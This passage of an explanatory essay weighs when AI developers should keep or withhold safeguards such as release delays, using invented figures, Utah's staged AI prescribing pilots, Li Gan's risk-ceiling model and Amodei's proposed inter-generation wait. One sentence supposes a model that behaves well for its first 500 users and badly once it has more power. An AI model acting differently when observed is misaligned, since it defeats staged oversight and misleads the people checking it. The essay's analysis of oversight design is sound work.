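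Information about b is also worth little when the experts nearly agree. If they put b at 0.3 and 0.4, the average is still 0.35 and the company should still delay, but learning which expert was right would gain it only 0.2 points. At k = 0.02, studying b would gain it nothing even with the original estimates, because delay is better at both values of b. A company should therefore find out whether its delay helps rivals before it spends much on measuring how dangerous they are.

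### Acting before the answer arrives

A company can often study the competing risk while the safeguard is in place. Suppose the delay would last six months, a study takes one month, and the delay's benefits and harms build up evenly. The company could start the delay and release the model after a month if b turned out to be 0.6. On average, this would lower total risk by about 1.6 points, nearly as much as if the company had known b from the start.

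Releasing first and adding the safeguard later may be impossible. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't take back the copies and train them for longer. But if the model runs on the developer's own computers, it can switch on a filter at any time. If such a filter had the same effects as the delay, the company could release without it, add it a month later if b was 0.1, and still gain about 1.5 points. A developer that is unsure should therefore be much more reluctant to leave out a safeguard that it can't add later.

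This assumes that nothing terrible happens during the first month and that the company would really change course. Customers who are used to an unfiltered model will object to a filter, and a team that has planned around a long delay may find reasons to wait the full time.

### What the average leaves out

The calculation assumes that the target risk is 0.2 whatever the competing risk is. If poor security raises both, the target risk might be 0.1 when b is 0.1, and 0.3 when b is 0.6. If the delay removes a quarter of the target risk in each case, the average target risk is still 0.2 and the average cut is still 5 points. But the average net gain is now −0.16 points, because most of the cut comes in the case where something else will probably cause a disaster anyway.

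Some losses are also worse than others. People might recover from a wave of cyberattacks carried out with rivals' models, but not from permanently losing control of AI. If a catastrophe from the competing risk were only half as bad as one from the company's own model, delay would be better at both levels of b. Its average benefit would equal a 2.6-point cut in the risk of the worse catastrophe. If the catastrophe from the company's own model were instead half as bad as the other, delay would do harm equivalent to a 1.6-point rise. A company should therefore determine which losses would be permanent before refining its probabilities.

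### Between keeping and dropping

The table adds two options to the company's original two choices. One is a shorter delay of three months, and the other is the limited release from the earlier example of selective access, in which only approved users get the full model. The shorter delay removes 3.5 of the 5 points, because the company does the most useful work first, and raises the competing risk by 5 per cent. Limited release removes 4.5 points and raises the competing risk by 2 per cent.

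| Option | Net gain in points, b = 0.1 | b = 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six-month delay | +3.7 | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Three-month delay | +2.7 | −1.1 | +0.8 |
| Limited release | +3.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 |

With these invented figures, limited release is the best option whichever expert is right, so the company doesn't need to settle their disagreement. A real choice will rarely be this clear. But a developer that considers only the full safeguard or none may spend months arguing about b when a modest redesign would have made the argument unnecessary.

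### A safeguard that loosens in stages

Utah is testing a safeguard that starts strict and relaxes as evidence comes in. In October 2026 it let an app from the New York company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor writing the prescription. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the AI prescribes without waiting for approval, and a physician reviews its decisions weekly. After that, monthly checks cover at least a tenth of its prescriptions.

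The competing risk is that people get treated late or not at all. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, cites a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, adds that dermatologists who see fewer acne patients would have more time for melanoma. If a physician had to approve every prescription indefinitely, the app would free up much less of that time.

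The state has also kept the target risk small. The AI can choose from only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. Nolla must report any harm to a patient within 24 hours and must report how often its AI agrees with the reviewing physicians.

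Checking a hundred patients can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious error among them, the state could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, it could be equally confident that the rate was below 0.6 per cent. Later sampling would find rarer errors only slowly. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of those was dangerous, a physician who checked a tenth of them would find a dangerous one about every ten months.

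The state can also require good results before it loosens oversight. In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions are renewed, and the next 1,000 after patients already have their medicine. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI's decisions to match the physicians' in more than 98 per cent of cases in the first stage and more than 99 per cent in the second. An AI that physicians disagreed with 3 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second.

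Critics doubt that the state should run such pilots at all. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that he doesn't think AI tools can meet the standards for practising medicine alone. When Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's earlier pilot, the state replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) calls each agreement of this kind a "controlled test". The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list.

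Staging works well for acne because mistakes appear quickly, do little damage and can be corrected. A developer could use it for similar faults, such as a filter that blocks too many harmless requests. Staging would reveal much less about misalignment, since a model might behave well for its first 500 users and badly once it had more power. A developer also can't use staging to decide how far to loosen a safeguard against human extinction, because no one could correct the mistake after observing it.

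### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Sometimes the competing risk is fairly clear and the main uncertainty is how much the safeguard achieves. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan considers a regulator that wants to promise both that the risk of catastrophe in any month will stay within a ceiling and that no stage of advanced AI development will arrive more than 12 months late, because by then a rival could overtake. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research turns out to be, which it won't know when it writes its rules.

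Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Some of the danger comes from running the current model and some from each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both:

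monthly hazard = (hazard from the current model + hazard from the next step) × e^(−S)

Without any safety research, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492, so S must reach at least ln(2.82/0.0492), or about 4.05. A laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety could add about 0.236 a month, so it would need 4.05/0.236, or about 17.2, months to reach that level. It has 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If research were less than 17.2/30, or 57 per cent, as productive as Gan assumes, no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

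The laboratory also has to build the models in those 30 months. In a plan that Gan calls "learn-then-replay", it spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development work that would have taken half of its computing power takes an eighth. The laboratory puts the rest into safety, and customers get nothing until development ends. Under this plan, the laboratory keeps both promises if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed.

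| Lowest productivity that the regulator can't rule out | Can it make both promises? | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the assumed value | No | – |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes, after 12 months of learning | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, after 7.5 months of learning | 4.1% |

In the 69 per cent row, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, including all of the value from the first two years. In the last row, the risk is also 8 per cent, but customers lose less than a third as much over the five years. Evidence that safety research works well is therefore useful even to a regulator that has already decided to require a delay, because the regulator can then require a shorter one.

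An early pause is best unless stronger models make safety research much more productive and much of the early knowledge stops being useful. If research becomes three times as productive and half the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start a year-long pause is just after month nine. Pausing in the last three months helps less, even though three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls then, because the current model is already dangerous to keep running and little development remains that could benefit from new safety knowledge. With the usual share of computing power going to safety, a short pause that begins after about month 16 does more harm than good.

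The figures of 8 and 75 per cent are not forecasts. Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, whose members judged how long development would take, how dangerous it would be and how far a strict safety regime could reduce the danger. Their judgment that such a regime would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent determines the assumed productivity of safety research. Gan points out that nobody has measured that productivity.

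Some results are less sensitive to these judgments than others. If development took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the regulator could still make both promises at a productivity of 59 per cent, but the five-year loss would rise from 13 to 43 per cent. If half of all safety knowledge stopped being useful as models improved, learn-then-replay would need research to be more productive than Gan assumes. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys and that somebody can measure the monthly hazard. The ceiling alone gives little protection, since a laboratory that stayed exactly at it for 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. The plan's risk is much lower because it stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

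### Amodei's proposed wait

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a much shorter delay. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The company could use the model for safety work meanwhile, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could get longer.

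Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of what such waits might achieve. With the usual share of computing power going to safety, 90 days of research removes about 22 per cent of all later hazard, and 14 days removes about 4 per cent. If the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, the figures would be about 50 and 10 per cent. These are upper limits, because Amodei's rule would let the company continue ordinary development with its older models. The next model would then arrive less than 90 days late, leaving less extra time for safety research.

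The closest rule in Gan's paper requires laboratories to do their research with older models. If safety research achieved nothing, a version of that rule strict enough to use up the whole year of permitted delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by almost 17 percentage points, because the rule slows the laboratory most near the end, when its models are most dangerous to keep running. Amodei's wait is far shorter, so any such effect should be much smaller. The exemption for safety work should also help, since safety researchers would get to use each new model before the people building its successor.

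In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near a cliff, with Anthropic offering to slow down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 days would add at most 360, close to the full year Gan allows before a rival catches up.

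Amodei rejects a complete stop because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. The proposed wait is a reasonable first step for someone unsure how much time safety research needs, provided the agency really would extend it. But it puts the burden of proof on the agency, since an AI company could go ahead after 90 days unless the agency found a reason to stop it. In Utah's pilot, by contrast, Nolla starts under full supervision and has to perform well before that supervision is relaxed.

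### Questions to answer before withholding a safeguard

Whoever makes the decision should write down their reasoning so that others can check it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest that decision-makers also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. They tried their method on a fictional robot company that wanted an AI to write its code, and the exercise led them to change the design as well as the paperwork. The questions below are ordered so that answering an early one can save work on later ones.

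1. What loss is the safeguard meant to prevent, and how much less likely does it make that loss?
2. Does using the safeguard make any other risk worse, and what is the evidence? If it doesn't, only its burden can justify withholding it.
3. Would a shorter, cheaper or narrower version keep most of the benefit?
4. How large would the competing risk have to be before withholding lowered total risk? If every believable estimate falls on the same side of that level, the developer can decide without measuring the risk more precisely.
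5. Do the risks rise and fall together, and how would rivals respond if the developer kept the safeguard or dropped it?
6. Which of the possible losses would be permanent?
7. Could the developer add the safeguard after release, or remove it early? If it can remove the safeguard but not add it later, it should normally start with the safeguard in place.
8. What could a study of the competing risk find that would change the decision, and can the developer carry it out while the safeguard is in use?
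9. Who has checked these answers without standing to gain from the release?
10. What evidence, or what date, would bring the safeguard back?
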